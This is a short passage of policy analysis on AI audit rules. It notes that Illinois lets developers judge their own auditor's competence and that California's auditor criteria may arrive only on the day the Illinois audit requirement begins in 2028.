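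Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they saw, so readers can judge what a favourable opinion covers. But the law creates no body to approve auditors, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor has the "demonstrated competence" the act requires. California's criteria could help developers choose, but the agency's deadline for publishing them is 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins. The first developers to comply may have to choose an auditor before California has designated any.
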